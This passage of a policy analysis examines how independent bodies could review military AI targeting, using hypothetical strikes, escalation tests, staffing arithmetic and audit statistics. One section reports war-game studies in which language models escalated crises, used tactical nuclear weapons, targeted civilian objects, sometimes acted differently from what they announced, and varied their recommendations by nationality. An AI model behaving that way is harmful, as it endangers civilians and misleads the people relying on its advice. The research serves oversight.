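In the same speech to the Security Council, Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Aviation has national regulators that can ground an aircraft type they consider unsafe, and independent investigators who can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder after a crash. The proposals for military AI include neither kind of body. GC REAIM does mention the International Civil Aviation Organization, but as a model for an agency that would promote standards.

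By analogy, a national board for military AI could order an armed force to stop using a targeting program until engineers corrected a fault. Unlike the Pentagon's senior reviewers, its members would not belong to the department that wanted the weapon. Separate investigators could have the right to collect logs and interview officers after an attack.

At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, supported a civilian version of the power to halt. When asked whether governments should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to AI models in an emergency, she agreed and said it had to be a condition of the sale. She was concerned about small countries that depend on foreign companies. A European army that buys American targeting software is in a similar position and could ask for a similar condition.

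A board might suspend a system in the middle of a battle and leave soldiers without protection. An airline can usually fly another aircraft, but an air-defense battery may have no substitute for a suspended system. Mottley's argument that a buyer must be able to stop using what it bought does not address this problem. A narrower power might address it. For example, a board could forbid a program from recommending buildings as targets based on records more than a year old, but still allow its use against missiles.

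### How the designs compare

An asterisk marks a design that applies to military targeting only by analogy. "Open" means that a design's proponents have not settled the point or that governments have not made it clear.

| Design | Members | Trigger | Timing | Access | Criteria | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert network (GC REAIM) | Experts from different regions | Reported incident or peer review | Mostly after fielding or an attack | What states submit | Partly humanitarian | Advice |
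| AI Incidents Agreement (GC REAIM) | Governments | An incident, not yet defined | Peacetime, before and after incidents | Some transparency | De-escalation | Binding rules, enforcement open |
| US–China channel | Two governments | An AI incident | After an incident | What each side tells the other | Mainly de-escalation | Open |
| Multi-party verification | Participating states | Open | Mostly before fielding | Weights, code, data and logs | Dangerous capabilities | Open |
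| Military factory inspections | Inspectors | An agreement on AI | Before fielding | Production sites | Particularly powerful weapons | Open |
| Soft-law framework (GC REAIM) | States | Open | Open | Open | Partly humanitarian | Non-binding |
| International AI Agency* | Main AI states | Inspections, starting with trials | During development | Data centres | Safeguard standards | Open |
| Secretary-General's framework* | UN member states | Open | Testing, and reports after incidents | Basic transparency | Safety of advanced models | Open |
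| National board* | Independent appointees | A fault or a harmful attack | After fielding | Logs and witnesses | Safety | Suspension |

The expert network has the clearest humanitarian criteria, which concern harm to civilians and others the law protects. Its peer reviews would presumably measure armed forces against the commission's other recommendations, including compliance with humanitarian law and alerts when a system encounters a threat to protected people. But the commission has not written a test for harm to civilians, so the criteria in that row are only partly humanitarian.

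The AI Incidents Agreement and the channel between Washington and Beijing use de-escalation criteria, so they would matter most when a mistake might start or widen a war, even if it killed nobody. The inspectorates would look at what a system can do, or at how dangerous a weapon is, rather than at the consequences of a particular decision.

GC REAIM's report contains criteria for both civilian harm and escalation but assigns them to different mechanisms. Its soft-law framework would draw attention to humanitarian law, but the commission proposes no escalation test for it. So none of these designs has one body that judges the same decision on both criteria. The two judgments can differ, since a strike on an empty radar station might harm no civilians but still bring another country into a war.

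### A mistaken strike near a border

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in hills along its border with a country that is not involved. One night the army's targeting software identifies a lorry as a rocket launcher, and an officer approves a strike after looking at the image for fifteen seconds. The vehicle is actually a crane lorry standing three hundred metres inside the neighbouring country. Engineers retrained the software a month earlier to recognise a new type of launcher, and it has sometimes mistaken cranes for launchers since then. The missile kills four border guards and three villagers, and by dawn the neighbour's generals must decide whether this was an attack on their country.

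**The AI Incidents Agreement** would be most useful in the first hours after the strike. If it required an immediate explanation, the army would use an agreed channel to tell the neighbour that the strike was a mistake and that it had stopped using the software near the border. The neighbour could then hold its artillery fire while it checked. If the agreement also covered behaviour near borders, it might have required the army to use a stricter approval procedure there, which could have prevented the strike. But the neighbour would have only the army's word that the software was at fault, and no outside body would decide whether the officer had taken the precautions the law requires.

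**Multi-party verification** would be most likely to help before the strike. Inspectors could have found the error by testing the model on pictures of crane lorries, if the army had given them the retrained version. Even then, they might not have objected, because their task would be to find dangerous capabilities that states had agreed to prohibit, and mistaking a crane for a launcher is a defect rather than a prohibited capability. They would have no role on the night of the strike. Weeks later, if the agreement allowed it, they could use the logs to help test the army's explanation by checking which version of the software was running, what the officer saw and how quickly the approval came.

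**The expert network** would come last. Months after the strike, the army might send an account to the incident repository, and other armed forces with similar software could check whether theirs made the same error. If the army sent nothing, the repository might have no record of the strike, since the commission does not specify whether the neighbour could file its own report. At the next peer review, experts might ask why nobody had tested the update on farm and construction vehicles, but the network could only recommend better tests, not order them.

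A country could join all three arrangements, because they work at different times and need different information. Even then, the officer would make the decision alone in those fifteen seconds.

Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules and guarantees in place. Under such a moratorium, the officer could not have relied on the software's identification, and the army would have needed other evidence that the lorry was a launcher. An officer might still have made the same mistake using a blurred drone picture. The neighbour would also have trouble proving a violation, because a crater doesn't show who or what first proposed the target. Human Rights Watch also asks for immediate transparency about the role of AI in armed forces, without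 which outsiders could not tell whether an army was observing the moratorium.

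## How could a decision be judged for civilian harm and escalation?

A reviewer can judge a targeting decision for civilian harm by finding out what the people who made it knew, what they expected and what else they could have done. Humanitarian law sets the standard for that judgement, but has no comparable rule on when an attack is too likely to widen a war. The risk of a wider war depends partly on how another government will interpret the attack. In both cases the reviewer can check some of the facts, but also has to make judgements on which reasonable people differ.

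### Estimating the harm

*Collateral damage estimation* is a procedure for predicting how many civilians an attack will harm. American forces follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), revised several times since. The instruction also governs the no-strike process for protected places such as hospitals.

An analyst works out how far a weapon's blast and fragments will reach, finds the buildings within that distance, and estimates how many people will be in them at that hour. If the number is too high, the analyst tries a smaller bomb or a night attack and estimates again. Analysts qualify through a five-day course with about twelve hours of practical exercises, according to an August syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). The course can probably be this short because much of the work is looking up values in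 tables.

A serious weakness of the procedure is that it estimates the harm *around* a target but takes the target as given. For the school in Minab, an analyst who trusted the old database record would have counted civilians in nearby buildings and treated the people inside the school as military personnel. Two journalists, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. One in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Just Security quotes their conclusion that some of the dead had been near a real target but many appeared to have died because intelligence was wrong or out of date.

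American doctrine used to include a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. The Pentagon dropped it in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. But staff may treat every strike below a cut-off as permitted, although the law forbids a strike expected to kill even one civilian if the military gain is trivial.

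### Was the harm excessive, and could anyone have avoided it?

Even with an estimate that a strike will kill two civilians, someone must still judge whether two is too many. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year. It found the proportionality rule easy to state but hard to apply, because the rule weighs civilian lives against military advantage, which are unlike things. Some cases are clear. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp merely because people there knit socks for soldiers, but an ammunition dump can be a lawful target even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In less clear cases, the committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to assign the same values to civilian lives and military advantage. It settled on the judgement of a "reasonable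 military commander" as the standard.

That standard exposes gross violations but leaves commanders a lot of discretion. The committee also did not settle how much danger an attacker's own troops must accept to spare civilians, which matters whenever a method that is safer for civilians is riskier for soldiers.

The duty to take feasible precautions is easier to review because it concerns what people did. A reviewer can establish who last looked at the target, whether staff considered a different weapon or time of attack, and whether anyone could still have stopped the attack.

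One of the committee's cases shows how much the judgment of a decision depends on the time available to make it. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee thought the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react to the train before the first bomb hit, and saw no basis for investigating that strike. Its members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but they recommended against investigating that too. By then the crew knew about the train, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that they could not have delayed the second strike.

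### A strike worked out in numbers

Suppose software lists a warehouse in a village as an enemy rocket depot. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

- Staff think there is an 80 per cent chance that the building is a depot and a 20 per cent chance that it has become a clinic.
- If it is a depot, the strike will kill two civilians who live nearby. If it is a clinic, the strike will kill 15.
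- A depot would hold 40 rockets.
- A drone can look again in two hours. If the building is a depot, there is a 90 per cent chance that the drone will see signs of it. If it is a clinic, there is a 10 per cent chance that the drone will see something misleading.
- If there are rockets, there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy will move them during those two hours without anyone noticing.

There is an 80% chance that the building is a depot, in which case an immediate strike would kill two civilians, and a 20% chance that it is not, in which case the strike would kill 15. The expected toll is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 civilian deaths. The collateral damage estimate would be two, because it is calculated as if the building were certain to be a depot.

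Now suppose the commander waits and attacks only if the drone confirms the target. The chance that the building is a depot and the drone confirms it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance that it is a clinic and the drone wrongly confirms it as a depot is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The commander will attack in 74 per cent of cases, and when he does, the chance that the building is a depot is 0.72 ÷ 0.74, or about 97 per cent.

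| | Attack now | Wait, then attack only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 100% | 74% |
| Chance of bombing a clinic | 20% | 2% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Expected rockets destroyed | 32 | 26 |

Waiting saves an average of about 2.9 civilians in the village and leaves the enemy with about six more rockets. The delay clearly saves lives if one rocket in ten kills somebody, but if one in two does, it causes about as many deaths as it prevents. The figure of six assumes a 10 per cent chance that the enemy moves the rockets. If the chance is 50 per cent, waiting leaves the enemy with nearly 18 more.

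Everything in the table is arithmetic, so two reviewers with the same inputs will get the same answers. An armed force can measure some of those inputs, such as the drone's error rates in trials and the number of houses near the warehouse. The 80 per cent is only an opinion unless the force has checked how often buildings it rated at 80 per cent turned out to be military. No measurement can show what 40 rockets are worth in civilian lives, or whether a two-hour wait was feasible for a commander with other targets and only one drone.

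The figure of 4.6 deaths also combines harms that fall under two legal duties, which a reviewer should assess separately. The chance of hitting a clinic mainly concerns the duty to verify the target, while the deaths of the two neighbours concern proportionality. A depot might be important enough to justify two deaths, but its importance does not excuse a commander who declined to check for a clinic when a drone could have arrived in two hours.

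The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains that the Pentagon's law of war manual allows a commander to attack despite some doubt, under certain conditions. Legal scholars Schmitt and Schauss (2019) question treating the required certainty as a fixed threshold. The example supports them, because 80 per cent certainty looks too low when taking another look would do little harm, but it might be enough if the rockets were about to be fired at a city.

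The result of the strike is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Four times out of five, the immediate attack would hit a real depot, and nobody would have reason to complain about the missing check. The ICTY committee said, in commanders' favour, that a few failures do not prove precautions inadequate if they worked in a very high percentage of cases. Both points are reasons to review a long run of strikes, including the successful ones.

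### Four tests for escalation

Reviewers have no settled rule for judging escalation, but they could ask an attack's planners four questions. The table applies these questions to the rocket depot and to a radar that warns a nuclear-armed enemy of incoming missiles.

| Test | Question | Rocket depot | Early-warning radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | If this is a mistake, can we undo it? | No | Yes if jammed, no if bombed |
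| Adversary's reading | What will the other side think we are starting? | Probably nothing new | Possibly a nuclear attack |
| Nuclear closeness | Does the target serve nuclear forces or their command? | No | Yes |
| Time | How long will both sides have to check the facts and talk? | Hours or days | Perhaps minutes |

*Reversibility* is the easiest to assess. A force jamming a radar can stop, and a ship shadowing another can turn away. If two options would achieve nearly the same thing, a reviewer can fairly ask why the commander chose the irreversible one.

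*Nuclear closeness* is a matter of fact, but the attacker may not know it. Governments hide their nuclear command systems, and one communications centre may carry both conventional and nuclear orders. Software that ranks radars by military value could put an early-warning radar near the top of a list because it is large and important, unless someone has given it data on the radar's nuclear role.

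*How an adversary will interpret a decision* is much harder to judge. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. A US presidential advisory board later concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", according to *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015) by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The archive has also published a speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, on the agency's "main objective" from 1981, which was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. But other documents from the archive suggest that some Soviet leaders exaggerated their alarm to gain an advantage, such as keeping new American missiles out of Western Europe. If historians with access to secret files still disagree about what Soviet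 leaders believed, a planner with an hour to decide cannot be very confident about an adversary's beliefs either.

*Time* matters because it lets people correct mistakes on the other three tests. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Slovic and the security scholar Lin warn that AI can speed up an escalating crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. More information helps leaders only if they have time to find out which parts are wrong.

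### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, an engineer in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at the system's command centre. According to Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*, he suspected a false alarm and waited for corroborating evidence instead of passing the warning up the chain of command. None arrived. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

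Petrov was assessing a warning rather than choosing a target, so the civilian-harm criteria would have been of little use to him. The escalation tests fit his situation well. Waiting was reversible, since he could still report an attack a few minutes later, whereas his superiors might not have been able to recall missiles launched in response to his report. The alarm also directly concerned nuclear forces, and it came when senior Soviet officials already feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would strike first under cover of its autumn exercises (National Security Archive, 2018).

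The common account that Petrov alone saved the world probably overstates his role, since he could not launch anything and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. His decision was also harder than it looks in hindsight, because if the missiles had been real, his delay would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. A reviewer who did not know how the night ended should still approve of what he did, because he looked for evidence from a second source before treating the first as true. American officers did the same in 1979, when computer errors produced warnings of a Soviet attack and radar and satellite reports showed that none was coming.

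Whether software would have done as well as Petrov depends on the rule it was given. A program instructed to report every alarm above a certain confidence level would have reported the alarm Petrov saw, while one that required confirmation from a second kind of sensor would have waited, as he did. A reviewer should therefore look at who set the rule and whether they considered false alarms.

### What language models do in war games

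Researchers have tested how AI handles crises by asking language models to play national leaders. Later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), though the models it tested are long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten simulations for each combination, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

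All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards de-escalation later. Among the models trained for safety, GPT-3.5 escalated the most. Its average escalation score rose from 10 to 26 in a scenario that began without conflict. Nuclear attacks made up no more than about 0.2 per cent of the four safety-trained models' actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time.

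These results had no human comparison. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three GPT models told to simulate teams of people. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon select targets. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A commander who used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers would therefore get much the same advice from each simulated adviser.

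Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear power and chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

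Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. His simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, after it had already chosen an extreme step. Gemini was the only model to start an all-out nuclear war deliberately.

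League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that language models may use nuclear weapons because of the instructions they are given rather than an inclination of their own. In their game, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war when the AI players set their own aims, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move instead of choosing from Payne's list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's study mattered. But their result suggests that anyone who reviews an AI adviser should check the instructions officers give it, which may matter as much as the model they buy.

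The largest experiment suggests that a single answer from a model is weak evidence of what it will recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries and the wording, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Another experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

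Drinkall (2025) comes closer to targeting in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, having run 90 simulated conflicts with three models and recorded what they attacked. All three chose some civilian objects as targets. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 did so 0.90 times. The average civilian casualties that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

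There is less evidence on current models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, asked models whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians by killing 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never attacked in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, but attacked 27 times when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test is too small to support a general claim about current models, but an armed force could easily copy its method by changing only the civilians' nationality and checking whether the recommendation changes.

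### What the war games leave open

None of these experiments tested a targeting system in service. Comparing a satellite image with a database is a different task from deciding whether a country should threaten nuclear war, and most of the models in the studies had no specialised military training and did not work with people. The percentages depend on invented scenarios and lists of options, so they do not estimate how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. They also do not show that people would follow the advice.

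The findings are more relevant to planning. Drinkall describes the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which is meant to use language models to draft operational plans and compare courses of action, first for the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. A model that changes its advice when someone rewords the question or adds a deadline is a risky basis for such a plan. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Until one exists, a reviewer can at least ask whether staff put the question to the model several times in different words, and what they did when the answers differed.

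### When the criteria conflict

Criteria for civilian harm and escalation often favour the same decision. For example, another drone pass before a strike reduces the risk of bombing a clinic and gives a nervous neighbouring country more time to ask what is happening.

Limiting civilian harm and avoiding escalation can conflict. An attack on an early-warning radar far from any house could be lawful and still convince the enemy that a nuclear strike was coming. Conversely, if a government forbids strikes near a border for two days while diplomats try to calm a crisis, rockets in that area may kill people whom an immediate strike would have saved. Those deaths are close to certain, while war might not break out even without the pause.

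A review could settle such conflicts by combining everything into a single score. Rivera and colleagues, for example, gave a nuclear attack 60 points and an act of posturing 4, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. That weighting may be reasonable for comparing models, and the researchers also tried others. In a real review, though, whoever chose the weights would in effect decide which attacks went ahead.

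It would be better to keep the findings separate and give them different effects. If an attack would break humanitarian law, nobody should carry it out, even if it might calm the crisis. If an attack is lawful but fails any of the escalation tests, the reviewer could send the decision to a more senior commander or a minister, who can weigh the risk of a wider war against the lives that would be lost through delay.

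The order matters because people can misuse de-escalation as a justification. A government may argue that one terrible blow will shock the enemy into making peace and save lives overall. Some of the models in Rivera and colleagues' simulations used nuclear weapons for roughly this reason. If a promise of de-escalation could excuse an unlawful attack, the escalation criteria would weaken the protection of civilians.

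### Can a legal body judge a strategic forecast?

Lawyers who review attacks usually avoid the wider politics of a war. The prosecutor's office at the ICTY deliberately assessed only how NATO had used force in 1999, not whether it had been entitled to use it. Keeping these questions separate makes sense because if the side with the better cause could ignore the rules, every government would claim to have the better cause.

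Escalation does not fall clearly on either side of that division. Some scholars argue that each use of force during a war must also be necessary and proportionate as an act of self-defence, which would let lawyers consider whether an attack widened the war too far. But the ICTY committee pointed out that it is often unclear who is acting in self-defence. A panel that had to settle that question first might never judge the attack itself.

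Lawyers already judge forecasts when they assess proportionality, which depends on the civilian harm a commander expected and the military advantage he anticipated. But there is more evidence for testing forecasts of civilian harm than forecasts of escalation. Armed forces have dropped many thousands of bombs and can compare their estimates with the actual damage. Nuclear crises are few, each had its own causes, and nobody can rerun one to see what a different decision would have done.

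Language models could help to produce such forecasts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined how models assessed the danger that a crisis around the Strait of Hormuz would spread. Their assessments did not default to apocalyptic predictions, and focused more on energy supplies, aviation and accidents such as stray missiles as events unfolded. Such sensible reasoning is encouraging, but a reviewer would need a record of correct predictions before relying on the models' forecasts.

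A legal body could therefore judge some parts of escalation better than others. It could establish whether the planners knew that a radar served nuclear forces, whether they had a reversible option, how long they had to decide, and whether anyone tried to contact the other government. It could also find that nobody had considered how the adversary would react, just as it might find that nobody had checked the warehouse. Predicting that reaction should be left to people who have studied the adversary's government and armed forces, and even they should give a range of likely responses and say how unsure they are. A legal body that called an attack "escalatory" because a war later spread would be judging the decision by its outcome, and by that standard Petrov's decision was right only because there were no missiles.

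## Can an oversight body keep pace and see the evidence it needs?

An oversight body cannot examine every target before it is attacked in a fast air campaign, unless the body has hundreds of staff and the armed force will wait for them. It can instead set limits in advance, look closely at the most dangerous kinds of target, and audit a random sample of attacks afterwards. The audit is useful only if the records exist, nobody has altered them, and the auditors choose which ones to open.

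### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers depends on three quantities:

reviewers = (targets per day × minutes per review) ÷ working minutes per reviewer

Suppose each reviewer spends six hours (360 minutes) of a shift on cases. Ten minutes is enough to read a file, and two hours might be enough to check a building properly, with a recent image and a call to someone who knows the area. These times are illustrative, and the slow campaign in the table is invented. The fast campaign has the tempo of the American attack on Iran. According to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 between 28 February and 6 April, or about 342 a day.

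| | Slow campaign | Fast campaign, average day | Fast campaign, first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets per day | 6 | 342 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers needed at 10 minutes each | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Reviewers needed at two hours each | 2 | 114 | 334 |

If a lawyer, an intelligence analyst and a specialist in civilian harm each spend two hours on every case, the body needs as many reviewers as there are targets struck each day, before allowing for days off. It would need more reviewers to check every proposed target, including those that forces didn't strike.

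US Central Command has nothing on this scale. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said its civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one (The Intercept, 2026). The team was never responsible for clearing every strike, but if it had been, ten people splitting the targets on an average day of the Iran campaign could have spent about ten and a half minutes on each, while one person would have had 63 seconds.

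Hiring more reviewers would not remove the delay. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time, LatestLY reported. A missile launcher can drive away in twenty minutes, so a two-hour review would come too late however many reviewers are free. Too few reviewers would also create a backlog. Fifty reviewers spending two hours on each case clear 150 targets a day, so if 342 arrive each day, more than 1,300 are waiting after a week. The commander must then slow the campaign or shorten the reviews, perhaps to the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets.

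Cooper has said that AI can cut work from hours or days to seconds, while people still make the final decisions, according to DefenseScoop. That saves time in preparing a target, but a reviewer may still need a new image and a telephone call.

Reviewers have much more time to check planned targets. Caine called the opening strikes "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The two-hour reviews that would need 334 people on the first day of the war would take three people less than six months beforehand. If the school in Minab was one of those planned targets, someone outside the planning staff could have reviewed it before the war. An early review goes out of date, so someone would have to compare the file with a new image shortly before the attack, but that is less work than a new review.

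### What can a smaller body do?

An oversight body can approve a system and its limits before anyone uses it. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly only 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Given those results, a body could have forbidden officers to rely on Maven's tank recognition in snow. That rule would have covered every later tank identification in snow without taking any of the reviewers' time during the campaign.

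Prior approval catches only the faults that someone thought to test for. It also needs enough testers, and GAO has warned that the Pentagon's operational-testing office will struggle to oversee tests effectively if its staff shortage continues.

An oversight body can also reserve individual review for high-risk cases. If one target in twenty qualifies, the average day of the fast campaign produces about 17 cases, which six reviewers could handle if each case took two hours. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill on military AI would have people further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. The Senate's draft defence act would sort systems into two tiers by risk and require a level of human judgement to match each tier.

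Choosing which features mark a case as high-risk is difficult. A rule based on expected civilian deaths probably would not have flagged the school in Minab, because the database listed the site as military. A rule based on the software's uncertainty might not have flagged it either, because the site matched its database entry. A rule based on how long ago the entry was last verified should have flagged it.

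The best markers are therefore facts that hold even if the target is mislabelled, such as the time since the last check or the distance to homes, a border or a nuclear site. Even then, a commander in a hurry has a reason to classify cases as low-risk, so the body would also need to check some of those cases, which it can do afterwards by sampling.

### What can auditors conclude from a clean sample?

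If auditors check a random sample of attacks from a campaign and find no violations, they can set an upper limit on how common violations were, but they cannot conclude that there were none.

If a fraction *p* of all attacks broke the rules, the chance that one randomly chosen attack was clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* were clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of *p* at which such a lucky draw would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

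(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If auditors check 300 strikes and find no violations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is 1 per cent. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, that is still compatible with 130 violations. With 30 clean cases the bound is about 10 per cent, or 1,300 violations, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent, or 13. If each audit takes one person two days, ten auditors can finish 300 in about three months, but they would need well over two years for 3,000.

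The calculation assumes that auditors will recognise every violation in the files they open. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles from 1 per cent to 2. A random sample would also probably miss a particular disaster, because any one strike, including one that hit a school, has only a 2.3 per cent chance of being among 300 cases drawn from 13,000. The body would therefore also have to investigate when families, journalists or soldiers report that something went wrong.

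The calculation is invalid if the armed force chooses the cases. The force could pick 300 careful strikes, and auditors could infer nothing from them about the other 12,700. The same problem arises if officers know beforehand which attacks the auditors will examine, because they can take more care over those.

Leaving out secret strikes weakens an audit nearly as much. Suppose the force withholds 1,300 strikes as too sensitive, and the auditors sample 300 of the remaining 11,700 and find no violations. Those 11,700 could still include 117 violations, and all 1,300 withheld strikes could be violations too. The highest possible violation rate consistent with the audit then rises from 1 per cent to almost 11. If the force draws the sample in secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether it kept redrawing until it got a sample with no violations.

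The auditors should therefore select the cases themselves from a complete list, using a published method, after the force has finalized the records. Nobody outside the US government could compile such a list for Maven. The number of American strikes its algorithms have aided remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

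### Which records does a reviewer need?

Traceability covers a system's components, settings, data and logic, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). A reviewer would need at least six records to reconstruct a targeting decision.

| Record | What it should contain | What a reviewer cannot rule out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Images and signals, with their dates | A recent picture already showed a clinic |
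| Model version | The exact program and its settings | A software update caused the error |
| Recommendation | Everything on the officer's screen, including warnings | The program warned the officer |
| Time spent | When the officer opened and closed each file | The officer approved without looking |
| Approval | Who approved, under what orders, and who objected | A superior had already decided |
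| Outcome | What the weapon hit and whom it killed | An apparent success killed civilians |

The Minab strike suggests that even a complete log of the targeting software would not give a reviewer enough evidence. An analyst had recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, CCTV reported, citing American media. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. A log of Maven alone might show only that the program and the officer relied on the same wrong entry, so a reviewer would also need the right to search systems that Maven never read.

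Guidance for civilian AI is more specific about which records to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log an agent's inputs, tools used, settings, outputs, and reasoning, including rejected plans. In a targeting case, a reviewer would want the rejected plans to see whether the software had offered a smaller bomb or a night attack. A model's written reasoning deserves some caution, because it can differ from the process that produced the answer.

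A bill that US Senator Mark Kelly introduced in 2026 would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions, and one from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require documentation and audits of high-consequence uses of AI. Just Security compared that year's Senate bills on military AI and found that they give little guidance on what a reviewer would need to reconstruct a decision, and that few require anyone to report civilian harm or overreliance on AI.

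The House draft of the defence act would usefully extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, and require the Pentagon to add auditability and traceability to the directive. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would add reporting requirements for commercial AI models already in military use (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill's guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary.

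### Why do records go missing?

Classification can keep investigators from knowing that there is evidence to request. Shabibi writes that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for seven years outside investigators had no reason to request the software's records.

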